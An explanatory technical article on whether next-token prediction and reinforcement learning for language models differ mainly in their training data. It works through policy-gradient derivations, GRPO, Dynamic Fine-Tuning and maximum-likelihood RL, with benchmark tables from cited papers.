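# Pretraining as reinforcement learning: do next-token prediction and RL differ mainly in their training data?

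## The two training objectives and the claim about data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train these models in two main ways. Next-token prediction uses text that already exists. The developers adjust the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of each piece that actually came next. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses text that the model generates itself. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

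Next-token prediction and RL both train a model by changing the probability it assigns to some text. Some researchers conclude that they are one learning rule applied to different data. Others argue that RL is a different kind of learning because of its objective, its feedback, or its use of text that the model itself generates. Who is right depends a good deal on what counts as data.

### Tokens, policies and the stages of training

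The pieces of text, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given "The quick brown fox", the model outputs 32,000 numbers, one per token, and training should raise the probability of "jumps". Once "jumps" is added to the input, training should raise the probability of "over".

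RL describes the same object in different terms. It calls the model a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from a course on training language models, explains how the other terms apply. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. A complete output sampled in answer to a prompt is a rollout. RL methods for language models can treat each token as a separate action or the whole rollout as a single one, and the network is the same in both cases.

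Developers usually apply the two methods in a fixed order. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a very large general corpus. Mid-training continues it on a smaller, curated corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is next-token prediction on chosen answers to prompts, and RL comes last. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data are public at every stage, which makes it possible to put numbers on the sequence. These are the amounts for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think:

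| Stage | Text | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | curated mathematics, code, question-answering, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged |
| Long-context extension | long documents mixed with mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
| SFT | about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning from other models | 45 billion tokens |
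| Preference tuning | pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| RL | the model's own rollouts, on a pool of about 105,000 prompts | roughly 11 billion tokens |

The RL figure is an estimate. The run made 750 updates, each on 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens. That gives 768,000 rollouts, not counting those the system generated and discarded. By this count, the model learned from about 500 times as much text in pretraining as in RL. Token counts understate how much computing RL takes, though, because generating the rollouts took about five times as much computing as learning from them. A later version of the model continued the same run to 2,300 updates, which would roughly triple the RL token total.

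The stages are less distinct than they appear in the table. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* treats the two as the same procedure on a different corpus. Most people readily accept that pretraining, mid-training and SFT differ mainly in their data, but whether this is also true of RL is contested.

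### Two objectives

Write $x$ for a prompt, which may be empty, and $y$ for a completion made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$, which is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens. Next-token prediction minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

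Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\mu$ is the distribution of completions in the training text, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over samples, and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. In pretraining the prompt is empty and $y$ is a passage of the corpus. The loss, called cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the actual token a small probability. If "jumps" had probability 0.2, that position contributes 1.61; at 0.8 it contributes 0.22. The tokens $y_{<t}$ always come from the training text rather than from the model's own guesses, which is called teacher forcing.

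RL maximises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all possible completions, each weighted by its probability under the model itself, $\pi_\theta$, instead of under $\mu$ as in the loss above. Developers estimate the sum by sampling rollouts from the model. It averages a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the completion was. In RL from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. For mathematics, the checker for Olmo 3 normalizes the final answer, compares it with a reference, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs test cases. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a language model scores the completion between 0 and 1.

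Maximising $J$ looks awkward, because $\theta$ enters only through the distribution of the samples, and a checking program has no slope to follow. An identity from calculus gets around this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

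This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest method that uses it. For each rollout, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. REINFORCE multiplies that direction by the reward and averages over a batch.

Raw rewards make a noisy signal, since a reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the model nearly always solves. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b(x)$, such as the average reward for that prompt, and weight each rollout by its advantage:

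$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x).$$

Worse-than-usual rollouts get a negative advantage, so the update lowers their probability. The baseline does not change the expected gradient. Probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert describes as the go-to algorithm for RL on language models, takes its baseline from a group of $G$ rollouts on one prompt and divides by their standard deviation:

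$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move on one batch. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on prompts that are very easy or very hard.

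The debate also relies on the distinction between on-policy data, text sampled from the current model, and off-policy data, text from any other source. Web pages and human demonstrations are off-policy, as are the reasoning traces in Olmo's SFT stage, which came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Even RL data are rarely strictly on-policy. Olmo's generators kept producing text while the learner updated, so some rollouts came from slightly outdated parameters, and the training loss included a correction for the mismatch.

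### What "data" can mean

Both gradients fit one template:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Three things can vary in it: the prompts $\rho$, the completions $\mu$, and the weight $w$ on each completion.

| | Prompts | Completions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | none | the corpus | 1 |
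| SFT | questions and instructions | chosen answers | 1 |
| RL | tasks with a way to score answers | the current model's rollouts | reward or advantage |

People who say that two runs differ "in their data" may mean any of the three, and the choice of prompts alone can make two runs differ, whatever their learning rules. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt before RL began and removed every prompt with a pass rate (the share of correct rollouts) above 62.5%. An SFT run on the unfiltered pool would train on easier questions on average.

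A harder question is whether the weights on completions count as data. If they don't, "the same data" means the same prompts and completions, and the claim fails in a simple case. Suppose we sample a large batch of rollouts from the current model, and a quarter of them are correct. Next-token prediction on all of them with equal weight gives an expected update of zero, because the gradients on text drawn from the model's own distribution average to zero. This is also why baselines are harmless. REINFORCE on the same rollouts moves the model towards the correct ones, and this difference comes entirely from the weights.

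Now suppose weights do count as data. A weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy in the corpus, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deletion. With a reward of 0 or 1, REINFORCE amounts to deleting the wrong rollouts and running next-token prediction on the rest. For such rewards the claim is true almost by definition, but only if "data" is defined broadly, so that the data include the checker's verdicts and change whenever the model does.

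Negative advantages fit this picture less well, because a corpus can't contain a negative amount of a document. One can remove them in expectation by dropping the baseline, but an actual batch still contains text whose probability the update lowers. Ettinger and colleagues showed how much this can matter in a comparison involving preference tuning, which trains the model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 across their benchmarks. Further SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Training the model to prefer those same answers over ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9. The comparison isn't a clean test of the objective, because the second run also saw the rejected answers. Still, both runs used the same good answers, so anyone who counts only those answers as the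 data needs another explanation for the different results.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that next-token prediction and RL differ mainly in their data has at least three versions, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The algebraic version of the claim is that both gradients fit the template above once prompts, completions and weights are free to vary. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, start from supervised learning and interpret cross-entropy as a policy gradient in which each token is a complete episode. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, start from RL and use the shared form as the basis for one training procedure across all stages. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a narrower equivalence for a toy problem in which the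 training text mixes short answers with long, worked-out ones. In that problem, the first round of training on the model's own correct outputs has the same loss as next-token prediction on the same mixture in different proportions. Anyone can check these derivations line by line, so the disagreement is mostly about what they explain. Wu and colleagues themselves point out that ordinary teacher forcing uses off-policy samples.

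The empirical version of the claim predicts that matching the training data would remove the differences in behaviour between the two kinds of model, including differences in what they forget and how well they generalise. Explicit statements of this prediction are hard to find. Lambert makes a weaker claim in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the data the largest factor in whether RL from human feedback succeeds. The lecture adds that the choice of RL algorithm mostly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort. But this compares RL methods only with each other, and the lecture lists the quality of the reward signal separately from the quality of the data. By contrast, the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* argues that the objective itself matters, because a model can reduce its prediction error by exploiting correlations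 between tokens in its context without learning the reasoning that produced the text. It hypothesises that later RL may not easily correct this.

According to the conceptual version of the claim, pretraining is a kind of RL in which the next token is the action and the reward is for matching the corpus. Wu and colleagues treat next-token prediction as this kind of decision process and use the idea to design new pretraining rewards. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$*, contrast passive learning from a fixed corpus with active learning online, a distinction the conceptual version denies. *RLP* proposes bringing RL into the last phase of pretraining to add exploration, which implies that ordinary pretraining lacks it.

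Part of this last dispute is about what "RL" means. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction that SFT trains a model to imitate expert answers, while RL trains it on its own generations using a reward. It also notes that RL can include offline RL, which involves no interaction with an environment, but then uses the term only for online RL. Pretraining fits the broader definition fairly easily but is excluded by the narrower one. Under the narrower definition, the remaining question is whether training a model on text it generates produces a result that training on a fixed corpus could not.

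## Next-token prediction written as a policy gradient

A few lines of algebra turn the cross-entropy gradient, which is an average over corpus tokens, into a policy gradient, which is an average over tokens sampled from the model. The policy gradient needs an unusual reward for the two to be equal. Several groups have built training methods on this result.

### The derivation

Take one position in a training text. Write $s$ for the context (all the tokens before that position), $a$ for any token in the vocabulary, and $a^*$ for the token that actually comes next. Next-token prediction raises $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$. By the chain rule,

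$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid s) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)}.$$

Only one token appears here. An indicator $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$, which is 1 for the data token and 0 for every other token, extends the expression to a sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$= \sum_a \frac{\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The identity behind REINFORCE, $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, now applies to each term. It puts a factor $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in front, and a sum weighted by the model's own probabilities is an average over tokens sampled from the model:

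$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],\qquad r(s,a)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

This is a policy gradient for an episode one token long. The reward is $1/\pi$ for the data token, where $\pi$ is that token's probability, and 0 for every other token. The $\pi$ in the reward is treated as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

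Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Under softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, minus the probabilities. Cross-entropy therefore moves the logits in the direction

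$$(0,\,0,\,1)-(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)=(-0.7,\,-0.2,\,0.9).$$

The policy gradient produces the same average update by sampling. The third token is drawn one time in ten and has a reward of 10, while the other tokens have a reward of 0, so the average is $0.1\times 10\times(-0.7,-0.2,0.9)$. With a plain 0/1 reward, the third token's reward would be 1 instead of 10, and the average update would be $(-0.07,-0.02,0.09)$, one tenth as large.

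The wrong tokens lose probability even though they earn 0 rather than a penalty. Haoyuan Wu and colleagues, who give this derivation in *Diversity or Precision?*, explain that softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one. They contrast this with RL, which often penalises wrong actions explicitly, but the contrast depends on the choice of baseline. The average reward in the example is 1. Subtracting it gives the third token an advantage of 9 and the others −1, but leaves the expected update at $(-0.7,-0.2,0.9)$.

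### What kind of reward this is

A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, however likely the model was to produce it. The reward in the identity changes with the model. It is 10 for a data token the model gives probability 0.1, 2 at probability 0.5, and close to 1 when the model is nearly certain. Its expected value is $\pi \times 1/\pi = 1$ for every setting of the parameters, so there is nothing to maximise, and letting the gradient flow through the reward gives an update of zero. The identity therefore equates two gradients at one moment of training, but it doesn't supply a fixed reward that next-token prediction maximises.

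The rewriting also doesn't make next-token prediction a form of trial and error. The algebra works for whole passages too, if generating the exact passage earns a reward of one over its probability. If a model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.8, it would generate that passage about once in five billion attempts and receive a reward of about five billion. No RL run could learn from such a signal. Cross-entropy computes the same average gradient exactly from a single copy of the passage, because the corpus already contains it and the model doesn't have to generate it by chance. In the one-token version, the contexts still come from the corpus, and the sampled token never becomes part of the next context. The rewriting uses the corpus token $a^*$ to compute the reward instead of using it as the sample.

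*One-Token Rollout* (2025) actually samples from the model. At each position in a training text, it draws several tokens and compares them with the data token. It can also give wrong tokens a negative reward, which directly discourages plausible mistakes.

### Matching tokens or matching frequencies

In the worked example, removing the $1/\pi$ factor only shrank the step. When a context has more than one possible continuation, removing it also changes the policy that training converges to.

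Suppose "The quick brown fox" continues with "jumps" 70% of the time and "leaps" 30% of the time, and let $q$ be the model's probability for "jumps". The two objectives are

$$\text{expected log loss} = -0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q),\qquad \text{expected 0/1 reward} = 0.7q+0.3(1-q).$$

The log loss is lowest at $q=0.7$, where the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The 0/1 reward equals $0.3+0.4q$, so it is highest at $q=1$. A model that samples at the true frequencies matches the text 58% of the time, and one that always outputs "jumps" matches it 70% of the time. Next-token prediction therefore trains the model to be calibrated, with probabilities that match the frequencies, whereas a 0/1 matching reward trains it to always choose the most likely token.

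Averaging the identity over the corpus turns each token's reward into its true frequency divided by the model's probability for it. *SNCE* (2026), a paper on image generation, derives this form for training targets that spread over several tokens. Suppose the true frequencies are 0.7 for "jumps" and 0.3 for "leaps", but the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is then 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for "jumps" and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for "leaps", so the expected update lowers the probability of "jumps". When the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, both rewards are 1 and the expected update is zero. Without the $1/\pi$ factor, the rewards would stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and training would raise the probability of "jumps" until the model wrote nothing else.

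Some introductions to the subject blur this difference. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) begins with a policy gradient for classification that rewards accuracy. It then replaces the probability of the right label with its logarithm, on the grounds that a logarithm is monotonic and does not change the optimum. That holds if every context has one certain label, which is rarely true of text. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, but a network treats similar contexts alike, so it still has to learn from contexts that are similar but continue differently.

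A score is proper if honest probabilities maximise its expected value. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, rely on an older theorem that the logarithm is, up to scale and a constant, the only proper score that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome. Any other weighting based only on the data token's probability therefore loses the calibrated optimum, where the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

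Proper alternatives to log loss must also depend on the probabilities of the other tokens. One example is the Brier score, $2\pi(a^*)-\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. The first term is twice the matching reward, and the second subtracts the chance that two samples from the model agree. This penalty moves the optimal probability in the fox example from 1 back to 0.7. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with scores of this kind and reported better generated text than with log loss.

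### Fine-tuning without the 1/π factor

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, treat the $1/\pi$ factor as a defect. They argue that it produces very large gradients wherever the model finds an expert's answer unlikely, and that this is a main reason why SFT generalises worse than RL. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability, held constant:

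$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that no gradient flows through the bracket. Every data token now earns a reward of 1, so DFT follows the gradient of the plain matching reward. Yongliang Wu and colleagues trained five open models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics collection, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

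| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

A second experiment bears more directly on the claim about data. The smaller Qwen model generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and the roughly 140,000 correct ones were kept. Ordinary next-token prediction on these answers scored 23.97, and DFT scored 35.43. GRPO, with fresh rollouts, scored 32.00. The first two runs learned from the same kind of filtered answers, so if loss weights don't count as data, most of the 11-point gap between them must come from the objective.

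The gains are large, but the explanation for them is doubtful. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on the logits stays bounded. In the three-token example, if the correct token's probability fell from 0.1 towards zero, the update on its logit would rise only from 0.9 to 1, because the small chance of sampling the token cancels the large reward. The method also doesn't match its derivation, which applies to whole answers and calls for weighting each one by its total probability. When Yongliang Wu and colleagues tried that on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 15.75, slightly below its 15.92 before the training, and only the token-by-token version improved the score.

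A simpler explanation is that DFT gives very little weight to tokens the model rates as unlikely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, observe that DFT is essentially the same as maximising the data token's probability $p$ instead of its logarithm. The update on that token's logit is then $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for log loss. At $p=0.01$ these are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the DFT update is a hundredth as large. To test whether this matters, they trained with log loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full log loss averaged 22.67, maximising $p$ averaged 36.51, and log loss without the unlikely tokens averaged 38.16. On LLaMA-3.1-8B the figures were 6.49, 10.56 and 10.33. Leaving out a token's loss amounts to filtering the training targets, so next-token prediction with better-chosen targets seems to provide most of the benefit.

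The change of goal probably contributes to DFT's gain too. Yongliang Wu and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 1, which means sampling straight from the model's probabilities. A model trained to put more probability on the likeliest token makes fewer stray choices at that setting. Sampling an ordinary SFT model at a lower temperature would also favour likely tokens, so some of the gain may be available without any change in training. Wu and colleagues also found that DFT pushes token probabilities towards both extremes. The tokens it pushes down are mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let", which vary a lot between good solutions.

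Learning less from surprising tokens hurts when those are the tokens the model needs to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Gaotang Li and colleagues propose the average probability that the model gives to the training text before fine-tuning as a rough guide to which objective will work better. DFT-like objectives did better on mathematics, where this average was about 0.8, and neither kind clearly won on medical reasoning, where it was about 0.5. Log loss did better on puzzles that draw letters out of text characters, where the average was about 0.01; they assume this format was absent from pretraining. This also explains why we shouldn't expect a 0/1 matching reward to replace cross-entropy in early pretraining, when nearly every token is surprising. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation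 Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a related limit in synthetic tasks, where DFT helped if the data were too hard for the size of the training set but fitted highly complex data poorly.

### Anchors and groups

DFT's weights come from the model that it is training, which creates a feedback loop: likely tokens get larger weights, become likelier, and get larger weights still. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. They compared the methods on medical questions, using LLaMA-2-7B, and on mathematics, using Qwen2.5-7B, with training sets of different sizes:

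| | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 30,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.93 | 19.15 |
| SFT with the penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 27.66 | 26.04 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 27.18 | 30.50 |

The anchor matters most on the small medical set, where plain DFT made the model worse. The penalty does little for ordinary SFT, so the benefit comes from combining it with the reweighting. In mathematics, the anchored version is slightly ahead at 10,000 examples and slightly behind at 30,000. The medical and mathematical columns use different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the subject. *PriFT* (2026) repeated the analysis of drift with ordinary SFT and found a weaker form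 of the same self-reinforcement. It recommends taking the loss weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, which breaks the loop.

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, April 2026) keeps part of the $1/\pi$ factor. Its method, Group Fine-Tuning, multiplies a token's update by the token's probability only when that probability is below a threshold, which worked best near 0.7. It also moves closer to actual RL by collecting eight answers to each question (one from the dataset, three from a larger model and four from the model in training) and scoring them against each other, as GRPO does.

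An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separates the two changes. On the MATH benchmark, SFT scored 60.66. Adding the threshold raised this to 63.91, adding the groups raised it to 65.97, and adding both raised it to 70.50. The groups also helped more than the threshold on the other two benchmarks. They add new text too, but ordinary SFT on a mixture that included the larger model's solutions scored 60.41, so those solutions did not help by themselves. On this evidence, comparing good answers with bad ones contributes more than correcting $1/\pi$. The same experiments showed another failure of DFT, which left LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct below its starting point on five of six benchmarks, whereas Group Fine-Tuning improved all six.

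### Changing the reward during pretraining

Haoyuan Wu and colleagues apply the identity much earlier in training. They replace the data token's reward with

$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{\beta}},$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy when $\beta=0$. A data token at probability 0.1 then earns 10. With $\beta=-0.25$ it earns 10.6, and with $\beta=0.5$ it earns 8.9. Negative values concentrate the model's probabilities ("precision") and positive values keep them flatter ("diversity"). Since the result is no longer a proper score, the optimum moves, but not far. With $\beta=-0.25$, a token that truly follows 89% of the time would get a probability of about 90% if the alternatives were many and rare.

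Two further variants leave the data token's reward alone and pay the wrong tokens: either −0.1 for those outside the model's 100 likeliest, or +0.1 for those among them. For each setting they pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, mid-trained them on 100 billion, and ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics. These are the average accuracies at the end, over six benchmarks with 128 samples per problem:

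| Pretraining reward | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.49 | 14.37 | 34.79 |
| Sharper ($\beta=-0.25$) | 21.34 | 16.18 | 36.06 |
| Flatter ($\beta=0.5$) | 21.37 | 14.49 | 32.41 |
| Unlikely wrong tokens penalised | 21.25 | 16.50 | 36.02 |
| Likely wrong tokens rewarded | 21.19 | 14.74 | 34.13 |

The 10B and 20B models use only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters per token, which is why the 10B model trails the 4B one. Haoyuan Wu and colleagues conclude that a sharper distribution gives RL more to explore, although practitioners often assume that a flatter one does. They report that once RL began, the flatter models quickly lost their variety and their answers became much shorter. The sharper setting beat cross-entropy at all three sizes, but the flatter setting finished level with the sharper one at 4B, which doesn't fit their description of a consistent advantage for precision.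 At 20B the flatter setting had the lowest average accuracy but the highest pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct (68.03, against 67.54 for the sharper setting and 65.55 for cross-entropy). The gaps are small, and they report one training run per setting.

These runs hold the corpus fixed and change only how much each token counts, so they test the objective's influence fairly cleanly. That influence was modest at these sizes, with the sharper setting gaining 0.9 to 1.8 points over cross-entropy.

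### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse RL is an alternative way to find a reward in next-token prediction. It starts from an expert's behaviour and works out a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is a special case of one such method, inverse soft-Q learning.

The argument reinterprets the logits. Let $Q(s,a)$, the logit for token $a$, stand for the total reward to be had from choosing $a$ and continuing well, with a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. Let $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ be the value of the context itself. Softmax then gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Choosing $a$ leads to exactly one new context $s'$, so $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$, and therefore

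$$\log \pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

When we sum over a complete answer, all the $V$ terms cancel except the value of the prompt. The log-probability of each token is therefore a reward for that token, up to differences in value that do not affect which policy is best. This equivalence holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the method does not restrict the reward further.

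This reward differs a good deal from $1/\pi$. Once SFT has finished, it is a fixed function, and it gives every token of any text a score, including text that the demonstrations never contained. Jiangnan Li and colleagues use it for further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up would favour short answers. To avoid this, they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

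$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

In one illustration, a worked answer about overtime pay multiplies by 2.2 where it should multiply by 1.2. The reward drops at the wrong digit and changes little on most of the other tokens. Dense-Path REINFORCE runs REINFORCE with this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts and demonstrations as in SFT. Starting from four different pretrained models, it outperformed the SFT models on four instruction-following benchmarks.

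The equivalence can't explain that improvement. If RL maximised $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ plus the theory's bonus for randomness, the best policy would be the SFT model, so training would change nothing. Dense-Path REINFORCE instead rewards whatever became more probable in the second half of SFT, omits the bonus, and trains on the model's own rollouts. No person or checking program supplied new information between the two stages, so any improvement came from the different target and the rollouts.

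## Reinforcement learning written as maximum likelihood

Reinforcement learning can also be written as next-token prediction. As the first section noted, REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own correct answers, but it gives some prompts more weight than others. Statisticians call the aim of next-token prediction maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible.

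### The gradient of the log pass rate

Take one prompt $x$. Its pass rate is the total probability that the model gives to correct completions:

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

REINFORCE raises $p$, whose gradient is $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. Suppose we raise $\log p$ instead. The chain rule divides the gradient by $p$, which is itself the average reward, so

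$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,]}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;r=1\big].$$

The last step is the definition of a conditional average, so the gradient of the log pass rate is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct rollouts. Davis and Recht published this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (October 2025). Tajwar and colleagues proved it again in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) and built a training method, MaxRL, on it.

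The correct rollouts are samples from the success-conditioned distribution, which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi^+_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

Next-token prediction on a corpus drawn from $\pi^+_\theta$ would average the same gradients. Suppose a prompt has three possible completions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the first two are correct. The pass rate is 0.4 and the success-conditioned distribution is $(0.25,\,0.75,\,0)$. Cross-entropy with that target moves the logits by

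$$(0.25,\,0.75,\,0)-(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)=(0.15,\,0.45,\,-0.6).$$

REINFORCE moves them by $(0.06,\,0.18,\,-0.24)$, which is the same direction multiplied by the pass rate.

The equivalence holds only if the target stays fixed during the step. Song and colleagues write the loss at step $t$ as $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+_{\theta_t}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, where $\theta_t$ are the current parameters and only the $\theta$ inside the logarithm varies. If the gradient also flowed through the target, the loss would equal $-\log p$ plus the entropy of the success-conditioned distribution. Minimising it would also reduce that entropy, which would push the model towards a single correct answer.

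### Expected reward as a first approximation

The logarithm has a standard series expansion around $p=1$, and each term in it has a meaning here:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent rollouts all fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Ordinary RL raises pass@1, the first term, so Tajwar and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

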